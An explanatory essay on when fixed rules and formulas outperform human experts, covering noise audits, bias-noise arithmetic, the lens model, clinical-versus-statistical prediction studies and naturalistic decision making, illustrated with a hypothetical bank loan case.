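# Consistent Automation and Human Judgment under Uncertainty

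## What do consistency, judgment and uncertainty mean?

Automation means that a device or system independently performs a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition closely follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, and it covers decisions as well as physical work. Lenders now use formulas to grant or refuse credit, and insurers use them to price policies. People used to make all of these decisions and still make many of them. A formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, even if the answer is wrong. A person may notice that a file is unusual and treat it accordingly, but may also treat two identical files differently for no good reason. Whether a system should take over a decision depends largely on which of these failings does more harm in that task, and on how much anyone can know in advance about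 the outcomes.

A hypothetical bank has two loan officers and a scoring formula. The formula adds points for income, years in business and past loans repaid on time, subtracts points for existing debt, and recommends a loan to anyone who scores at least 600. A baker applies for a loan to buy a second oven. She scores 580 because she missed three payments two years ago, and the formula would give her the same score tomorrow. According to a note in her file, she was in hospital during those three months. One officer reads the note and approves the loan. The other reads it, decides that the reason for the missed payments doesn't matter, and refuses.

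Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a longtime customer of a global financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices. Although the staff had the same guidelines, the offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

### Four properties

People use "consistent" to mean several things that need not go together. In the narrow sense, it means giving the same answer to the same case every time. The bank could test its officers for this by slipping the baker's file back into the pile a few months later. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay with real figures, reports that when pathologists saw the same biopsy case twice, their two ratings of its severity had a correlation of only 0.63, where identical answers would have given 1. Formulas do far better,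 but according to the essay only if people measure and code the inputs correctly. If one clerk counts the baker's weekend catering as income and another leaves it out, the formula returns two different scores.

A decision-maker should also ignore irrelevant differences, such as the typeface of the application or the weather on the day an officer reads it. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman mentions that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. A system that always gives the same application the same result can still be affected by irrelevant differences. If the formula awarded points for certain first names, it would give the baker the same score every time, but it would give a different score to an otherwise identical baker with another name.

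A decision-maker must also respond to changes that matter. A rule that refuses every loan applicant never varies and ignores irrelevant details, but it is useless because it cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau argue that an expert must both discriminate between different cases and treat similar ones consistently. Their index of expertise is a ratio that rises as a judge separates different cases more sharply and falls as the judge's answers to the same case vary more.

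The people who discriminate best between cases may not be the most consistent. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a set of weather scenarios. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. The three groups did not differ significantly on an index that combined the two measures. The researchers then changed the procedure so that participants could rely less on memory, which matters because anyone who remembers an earlier rating can repeat it.

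None of this guarantees accuracy, which is how close answers are to the true value or to the outcome that later occurs. A bathroom scale can give the same reading whatever its owner's mood and register every kilo gained, yet always read four kilos too high.

### Which differences matter

Asking a decision-maker to ignore irrelevant facts and respond to relevant ones assumes that someone already knows which are which. The two loan officers disagree about this. The one who approved the loan thinks the hospital stay sets the baker apart from other late payers. The one who refused thinks it doesn't, and might add that every late payer has an explanation. Both believe in treating like cases alike. In much of the wider dispute between consistency and judgment, people likewise accept this principle but disagree about which cases are alike.

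Evidence can settle part of the disagreement. If the bank has lent to enough people who fell behind during an illness, it can check how many of them repaid. If they repaid as well as other customers, the formula should have a field for illness. Often, though, the bank will have lent to too few such people to tell. Some questions of relevance are also not about prediction. A bank may decide not to count a customer's postcode even if it helps to predict default.

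Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance which facts are relevant, and standards, which leave that question until later. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as a statement that attaches a determinate result to one or more triggering facts. Korobkin's example is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver breaks by going faster, whatever the other circumstances. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves a judge to decide which circumstances mattered. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing, because lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a standard gets its content only afterwards. Because a rule is settled early, it can cover too much or too little, as when the speed limit catches a driver doing 70 on an empty road at dawn but misses one doing 60 in fog.

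A fixed rule can be complex. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between cases from the question of when someone draws those distinctions. A credit model with four hundred inputs is still a fixed rule in the sense used here, because it maps stated inputs to a decision in the same way every time, whether a committee wrote it or a computer fitted it to past loans. "Lend only to sound borrowers" is short, but it is a standard, and a loan officer needs judgment to apply it. Judgment means deciding by weighing the particulars of a case where no stated rule settles the answer.

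### Bias and noise

In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. His co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of a family guessing how long a new kitchen will take. Everyone guesses too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. The guesses also differ from one another, and that variation is the noise. Sibony insists on defining noise as "unwanted" variability because variety is sometimes harmless or even welcome. It is unwanted where there is a correct answer, as when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses and at least one must be wrong.

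A short piece of algebra connects bias and noise to accuracy. Suppose that a case has a true value and that an assessor judges it many times, each time afresh. Call the error on one occasion *e*, and the average of all the errors *b*, the bias. Each error is then *b* plus a deviation *d*, and the deviations average zero, because *b* is the average. Squaring the error gives *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaged over all occasions, the middle term disappears. The average of *d*² is the square of the noise, if noise means the standard deviation of the judgments. So, for repeated judgments of one case:

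mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the bank's officer values the baker's shop, which will serve as security for the loan, in thousands of dollars. Half the time the valuation is 7 too high, and half the time it is 3 too low, so the officer has a bias of 2 and a noise of 5. The mean squared error is 2² + 5² = 29, which is also the average of 7² and 3². A formula that always values the shop 4 too high has a bias of 4 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 16. The formula has the lower mean squared error even though it is twice as biased as the officer, who is closer to the truth half the time. This is one reason simple formulas have often done well in studies that compare them with experts.

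The result depends on how the bank weighs errors. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight and treats overvaluations and undervaluations of the same size as equally bad. If the bank lost money only when a valuation was more than 3 too high, it would lose money every time with the formula and only half of the time with the officer. The bank could also average independent valuations from several officers, which would reduce noise but not any bias they share. The average of three such officers would have a mean squared error of 4 + 25/3, or about 12.3, which is lower than the formula's error, and running the formula three times would not reduce that error.

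A fixed rule's bias in a single case is its error in that case. A formula that is 4 too high for one shop and 4 too low for the next has no bias across the pair, though it is wrong about both. In the same interview, Sibony also worries that an algorithm that learned from biased human judgments may repeat their bias, even though it removes noise for as long as nobody changes it.

### An audit of insurance underwriters

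An organisation can measure noise, unlike bias, without knowing the right answers. It only needs to give several people the same case and compare their judgments, which Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a noise audit in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). Their main business example is a study at a large insurance company. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, the study dates from 2015 and presented a series of cases to 48 underwriters, the employees who set premiums. According to strategy+business' review of the book, *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55 percent. Among claims adjusters, who decide payouts, it was 43 percent. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in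 expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

The percentage is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. Kahneman explains this calculation in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), where he gives the rounder figure of 50 percent. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which makes 55 percent. By Kahneman's method this gap is typical, although Insurance Thought Leadership presents it as an example of a more extreme one. The highest and lowest of 48 quotes would normally be further apart.

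These errors do not cancel out in the company's accounts, because the company loses money on business it quotes too low and loses customers when it quotes too high. One senior executive estimated the yearly cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, strategy+business reports, but the audit did not measure it. Inconsistency also raises a question of fairness. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, so a defendant's punishment depended heavily on which judge was assigned.

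strategy+business lists the book's three sources of this disagreement: level noise, where one person is more severe than another across all cases; pattern noise, where people react differently to particular cases; and occasion noise, where the same person varies from day to day. A gap between two underwriters on one policy may contain all three.

Kahneman goes further and tells his interviewer that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. The 55 percent figure alone doesn't support that claim. If the company's policies range from a corner shop to an oil refinery, underwriters who disagree by 55 percent about each may still tell the two apart very well. The value of their work depends on the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency that Weiss and Shanteau proposed. This kind of audit also doesn't measure accuracy, since it would have found no noise if all 48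 underwriters had quoted the same ruinous price.

### Risk and uncertainty

How far such arithmetic applies depends on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew between risk and uncertainty. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. Under "uncertainty", they don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. If the bank has made ten thousand loans to established bakeries and 4 percent of them failed, the next such loan is close to a risk. A loan to a company whose product nobody has sold before is an uncertainty.

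An officer can still write "4 percent" on the form for the second loan. Knight noticed that people state their opinions as so many successes in so many trials and then treat them like any other probability. He thought the best example of uncertainty was judgment itself, which people use to form the opinions about the future that guide most of what they do. Decision theory is best justified in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where someone can list every relevant possibility beforehand.

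He did not treat the boundary as absolute, because even true uncertainties show some regularity in groups. A bank with a hundred peculiar loans is therefore in a better position than a bank with one. He also thought that a person's judgments combine a stable element, the person's ability to judge, with accidental elements that change from one decision to the next, and that nobody had a way to separate them. A noise audit partly separates them by keeping the case the same while the judges or the occasions vary.

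Uncertainty affects the bias and noise terms of the error identity differently. An unchanged formula has no noise under any conditions, as long as people code its inputs the same way. People estimate its bias from comparable past cases, and without such cases they cannot tell whether the bias is small or large.

### Degrees of automation

A bank can divide the work between the formula and the officers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales for describing such divisions to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also considered which functions to automate, not just how far to automate. Their model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank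 might fully automate the collection of credit records but leave the choice of borrowers entirely to its officers. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with several steps. It names each level after the user's remaining role. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

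| User's role | Division of work | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The officer asks the system for a score |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | Officer and system build up the file in turns |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences | The system asks the officer how to read the hospital note |
| Approver | The agent asks only at failures, in high-risk states or where it needs consent | The officer signs off large loans |
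| Observer | The agent does everything and the user monitors | The officer reads the log |

Noise can return wherever a person makes the final decision. If the two officers see the score of 580 before deciding, their decisions may vary as much as before, or somewhat less if the score draws them closer together. An approver may sign without thinking, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. An observer can intervene only with an emergency off switch. At that level, the bank gets the full consistency of its formula, but an officer who happens to find the baker's note in the log can only stop the whole system and cannot approve her loan.

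## Why do fixed rules often predict better than experts?

A bank could compare its loan officers with a formula by having both predict which borrowers will repay, then counting the errors after a few years. Psychologists have made such comparisons since at least 1939, mostly with predictions about patients and students. Fixed rules have usually matched or beaten the experts, often with less information. But their advantage is often small, and in medical diagnosis they have seldom been clearly better.

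### Meehl's review

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasts and simple statistical formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information available to the clinicians.

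Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describe one of these studies, which followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-quarter grades by putting two numbers for each student into an equation. Counsellors who had also interviewed the students did no better than the clerk.

Kahneman and Klein write that Meehl blamed the clinicians' poor showing partly on systematic errors, such as ignoring base rates, the overall frequencies of outcomes. If only 5 percent of a clinic's patients ever become violent, a clinician who predicts violence for everyone with an alarming history will probably be wrong about most of them. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove (2005) credits Meehl with an even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason, and later studies mostly supported his conclusion. In *The Robust Beauty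 of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) writes that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study that favoured the clinicians, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed even that one.

### A model of each clinician

A formula fitted to past outcomes contains knowledge that an expert may lack. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a rule could beat an expert without being fitted to outcomes. He reanalysed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

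For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings. This method, which psychologists call bootstrapping, gave him a formula that imitated the psychologist and was built without using the diagnoses. He then measured how closely the ratings and the formula's scores each correlated with the diagnoses, with 0 meaning no relationship.

The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the person they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 percent of comparisons. But the typical gain was small, and in one group of 181 patients the typical psychologist was more accurate than the typical model, with 0.20 against 0.13.

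Goldberg blamed occasion noise, since a tired or distracted clinician applies the same policy less carefully, and the model removes that variation. Another of his results supports this explanation. When he averaged the 29 ratings of each patient, the composite scored 0.35, better than the typical model, but a model of the composite scored only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost whatever valid judgment a weighted sum couldn't capture. An organisation that can get several opinions on every case may therefore gain more by averaging them than by modelling one expert, although Goldberg considered averaging extremely inefficient.

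Both methods did worse than a formula Goldberg had published earlier, which adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two others. The formula scored 0.44 on the same patients, while the best of the 29 psychologists scored 0.39.

### Equal and random weights

Goldberg's models did not necessarily distill the psychologists' expertise. To test whether they had, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan replaced the experts' weights with random ones in five prediction tasks. They put the inputs to each task on a common scale and fixed the sign of each weight beforehand, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every input the same weight.

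The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes, averaged where there were several judges or formulas. For the last column, the researchers fitted weights to the outcomes of some cases and tested them on others.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
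| Graduate grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | no figure |

The random formulas did about as well overall as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat those models in all five tasks. The judges' weights therefore added little once a formula had the right inputs and the right direction for each.

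The table is weaker evidence about experts than it looks, because only the first and fourth tasks involved professionals working in their own field. The judges in the fourth task were a university admissions committee, and their score of 0.19 is very imprecise because it is based on only 23 students. The committee had admitted all of these students, so the score does not reflect any applicants it was right to reject.

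Some arithmetic shows why equal weights do so well. Suppose that *M* inputs on a common scale have an average correlation *v* with the outcome and an average correlation *c* with one another. The correlation between their sum and the outcome is:

*M*·*v* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)·*c*)

If three inputs each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates 0.9/√4.2, or about 0.44, with the outcome. The sum predicts better than any one input because the irrelevant variation in the inputs partly cancels out. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference. In an example from Dawes, where *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated inputs on a common scale, the formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate 0.80 with each other.

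Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights, as they did in three of the tasks. When there are few cases, fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each input to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

A simple sum can also predict well when the true relationship is more complicated. In the fifth task, Yntema and Torgerson showed people ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse by multiplying these properties in pairs and adding the three products. After practising with feedback, people made judgments that correlated 0.84 with the true values. A plain sum of the properties correlated 0.97, because an increase in any one always raised the value. Dawes thought that linear formulas succeed mainly under this condition, and that people can often meet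 it by coding the inputs sensibly.

### How often rules win

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, fixed rules were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In roughly half of the studies, the two were about equally accurate. The rules were more accurate on average regardless of the clinicians' experience.

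When a rule and an expert predict equally well, the rule is still the better choice where cost matters. Goldberg pointed out that a model, once built, frees the expert for other work, so the expert would have to be substantially more accurate to justify the extra expense. But an organisation that adopts a rule because of these studies should be more confident that it will save money than that it will improve predictions.

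### The lens model equation

The lens model, which developed from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, breaks an expert's accuracy into parts. Suppose that a loan officer rates many firms using the same cues, such as debt and income. A statistician fits one linear formula that predicts from these cues how well the firms later did, and another that predicts the officer's ratings. The officer's accuracy is then:

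*r* = *G*·*Re*·*Rs* + *C*·√(1 − *Re*²)·√(1 − *Rs*²)

- *r* is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the outcomes.
- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the formula that imitates them.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the officer weighs the cues much as the best formula does.
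- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer tends to depart from the usual policy in the right cases, for instance by noticing a rare, decisive fact that is not among the cues, which psychologists call a broken-leg case.

The equation comes from splitting each rating and each outcome into the part its formula predicts and a remainder. The fitting leaves both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with anything either formula predicts. Agreement between ratings and outcomes can then come only from the two predicted parts, which contribute the first term, or from the two remainders, which contribute the second. If the bank replaces the officer with the formula that predicts the officer's ratings, *Rs* becomes 1 and the second term disappears, so the formula's accuracy is *G*·*Re*.

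Suppose an officer has *G* = 0.9, *Re* = 0.8, *Rs* = 0.75 and *C* = 0.1. The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.04. The officer scores about 0.58, while the officer's own model scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model loses the 0.04 that came from the officer's extra insight but gains 0.18 by applying the officer's policy the same way every time.

To draw level, the officer would need a second term of 0.18, which requires a *C* of about 0.45. In general, the officer and the model are equally accurate when:

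*C* = [*G*·*Re* / √(1 − *Re*²)] · √[(1 − *Rs*) / (1 + *Rs*)]

An officer therefore needs less extra insight to match the model if outcomes are harder to predict from the cues, or if the officer follows a steady policy.

*Rs* falls whenever the officer departs from a linear formula, whether because he is tired or because he has read a note about a hospital stay, so it is not a pure measure of consistency. *C* helps to tell these cases apart, since departures caused by tiredness have no reason to match the outcomes. The equation also leaves out constant bias, which is part of the error identity. If the officer rated every firm ten points too high, *r* would stay the same, so the correlation can be high even when the ratings are biased.

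### How much insight experts add

In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model values from 78 papers. The averages below come from this working version, which covers 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version they published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.

| | All 259 tasks | 200 tasks with novices | 27 tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judges (*r*) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
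| Match between the two formulas (*G*) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability of the outcome (*Re*) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Predictability of the judge (*Rs*) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Agreement of the remainders (*C*) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model (*G*·*Re*) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Across all tasks, the models were more accurate than the people they imitated, but nearly all of this advantage came from tasks with novices. By Karelaia and Hogarth's calculation, the models beat novices by 0.11 and experts by only 0.01. This is because, with novices' average values in the equation, a judge would need a *C* of about 0.39 to match the model, and novices had 0.03. With experts' average values, the required *C* is about 0.23, and experts had 0.17. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts considered things that a linear model of their judgments couldn't capture.

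This weakens the case for replacing an expert with a model of that expert, but it does much less to weaken the case for a formula fitted to actual outcomes. The accuracy of the best linear formula, *Re*, averaged 0.74 in the tasks with experts, against 0.49 for the experts themselves. The true gap is smaller, because the researchers calculated *Re* on the same cases they used to fit the formula. Still, the formula's accuracy would have to fall a great deal on new cases to be as low as the experts'.

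Laboratory studies also supplied 208 of the 259 tasks behind these averages, often with only two or three unrelated cues. Cues in working life usually overlap, as income and savings do. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have distorted how much results seemed to vary between studies.

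### Did the experts have their usual information?

Critics have argued that these studies handicap the experts. Goldberg's psychologists had to use 11 numbers to diagnose people they had never met. A clinician would normally talk to the patient, and a loan officer might visit the borrower's shop.

In most of the studies that Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had more information than the formula, so a lack of information does not explain why the formula did better. In the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled in 2000, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview. An interview can supply vivid but irrelevant impressions along with useful facts.

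However, Dawes limited his claim to cases where the expert and the formula both use "the same codable input variables". He knew of no study in which clinical judgment predicted better under that condition. This leaves open how well experts use facts that nobody has coded, and on that question Karelaia and Hogarth found some support for the critics. When judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves, *C* averaged 0.13 and the models' advantage was 0.05, compared with 0.03 and 0.10 when the experimenters supplied the values.

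Dawes also heard the objection that researchers had picked poor experts. The one published exception to bootstrapping that he knew of involved people whose job resembled the task. Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and the models of the officers about 72 percent. But a few extreme values had distorted many of the ratios, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 percent of the models did better than their officers.

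This reversal shows how much the result of a close contest can depend on how a statistician prepares the inputs. Dawes added that a single ratio, of assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and that only nine officers did better while three tied with it. That figure would overstate how well the ratio predicts if someone chose the ratio after seeing the results, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the officers combined the five ratios well.

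### Diagnostic rules in medicine

Doctors often use short scoring rules to decide whether a patient needs further tests for a blood clot or a broken ankle. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between such a rule and a doctor's judgment on the same patients. It includes only rules that researchers had tested on different patients from those used to develop them.

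The rules rarely outperformed the doctors. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses among the patients they cleared, and in nine of these the rule cleared more patients. In eight comparisons, the rule missed a larger proportion. In the other two, it missed a smaller proportion, but only by sending more healthy people for tests or treatment.

Sanders and colleagues think the differences arise mostly because doctors and rules use different thresholds. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with a suspected clot. A cautious rule clears 500 of them and misses 5 clots, while a doctor clears 700 and misses 21. The rule misses 16 fewer clots but sends 200 more people for a scan. Which is better depends on how bad we judge a missed clot to be compared with an unnecessary scan.

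Remus and Jenicke, two critics of Dawes, had made a similar point in 1978, when they complained that correlations don't measure how much harm different errors do. Dawes replied that most social choices only require a good ranking, as when a university picks its best applicants. That reply works less well for a doctor, who has to decide how far down the ranking to keep testing. Even if a rule ranks patients better than a doctor does, a badly set threshold can still result in the wrong patients being sent home.

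The medical studies also have weaknesses. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many, they could not tell whether the researchers who applied the rule already knew the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. Other features favoured the doctors. Many doctors filled in a structured form, which may itself improve diagnosis. In some studies they also knew that every patient would have the definitive test anyway, which makes it easier to say that, for example, an ankle isn't broken. In a randomised trial in France, where the decision had consequences, doctors who used their own judgment ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients, compared with 79 percent under the rule.

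The review therefore limits the earlier findings without overturning them. Doctors who have just examined a patient can often match a short scoring rule, at least when they state their judgment for a study. The comparisons don't show what happens when doctors use a rule to support their own judgment, because nearly all the studies tested the two separately.

### People choose and measure the inputs

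Even when a formula predicts better than experts, people have usually chosen its inputs and decided which way each should affect the prediction. For example, someone decided that missed payments were worth recording and that more of them should lower a credit score. Dawes argues that expertise lies in these choices, because people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. Evidence from chess supports this view, since a grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert but knows which ones to look at.

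A study by Einhorn separates experts' ability to assess individual features from their ability to combine them into a judgment. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a regression formula combined them.

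The Denver police used a similar division of labour in the 1970s, when the city was arguing over which bullets its officers should carry. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and their answers covered three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these aims but did not choose between the bullets. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The city council accepted the resulting choice, which had more stopping power than the bullet then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury.

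## When does experience produce judgment worth trusting?

Most of the experts who were outperformed by formulas were predicting how a patient or student would turn out, often long before anyone could check. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who find out much sooner whether they are right. In 1985 he and two colleagues interviewed fire commanders, who decide where to send crews and hoses while a building burns. Their work led to a research tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people in their normal jobs. Researchers in this tradition generally doubt that universal rules can handle complex situations, and try to identify what experts notice that novices don't.

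### One option at a time

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander recounted a difficult incident, then answered questions about every point where someone could have acted differently. Commanders compared options at fewer than 12 percent of the 156 decision points, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options. At 127 of the points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do, usually in less than a minute. The commanders rarely felt that they had chosen between options.

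The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind met many times before. This tells the commander which signs matter, what to expect next and what people normally do.
2. The commander considers the most typical action first, without comparing it with others.
3. If there is time, or if something looks unusual, the commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems.
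4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and otherwise drops it and considers the next most typical action.

One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign while two of his crew held on to her. The standard harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and realised this would endanger her and the crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which attach from behind, and called for one, having considered all three options in less than a minute.

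Nobody had used a ladder belt in that kind of rescue before, so no list of options for a formula to score would have included it. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Someone who stops at the first workable idea may miss a better one, and the commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a simple rope.

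The model therefore depends on the first idea usually being good. *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, describes this as the model's most critical claim. Studies of chess support it. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which helps explain how grandmasters know which moves to look at. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which masters remembered positions from real games better than novices did, but did no better with randomly placed pieces, so their advantage came from knowing chess rather than from better memory in general.

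Klein and colleagues argue that people cannot get this kind of knowledge from a rulebook. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice, but useless to someone who cannot tell when that is. To a novice, any roof can feel spongy. Officers learn how a weakened roof feels by walking on many roofs.

In another fire, an officer led his men into a house and sprayed what looked like the source of the flames. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers inferred that he had noticed an unusual combination of heat, quiet and weak response to water.

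These interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they are right. The researchers relied on the commanders' memories and did not set out to measure correctness, though they found some errors of judgment. When a commander could think of no alternative to what he had done, the interviewers sometimes suggested one and counted the moment as a decision. The high share of decisions made by recognition therefore depends partly on what they counted. The researchers presented the model as a hypothesis for others to test.

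### The neonatal nurses

A well-known example of expert intuition in medicine comes from a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, so the researchers asked about specific incidents and worked out which signs the nurses had responded to. Some of these signs were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the results to train new nurses.

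*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes a similar problem with a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the infants who develop it. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Each may mean little by itself, so a nurse has to notice when several occur together. A formula could also raise an alarm when three signs appear, but only after someone had told its designers which signs to count.

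Experts often cannot explain their skill. Larrick and Feiler explain that a learner follows instructions consciously, and practice turns the steps into habits that need no thought, such as checking a blind spot while driving. Experts can also do worse when someone else sets out the evidence for them. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by a photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, perhaps because it drew their attention to irrelevant signs they would normally ignore.

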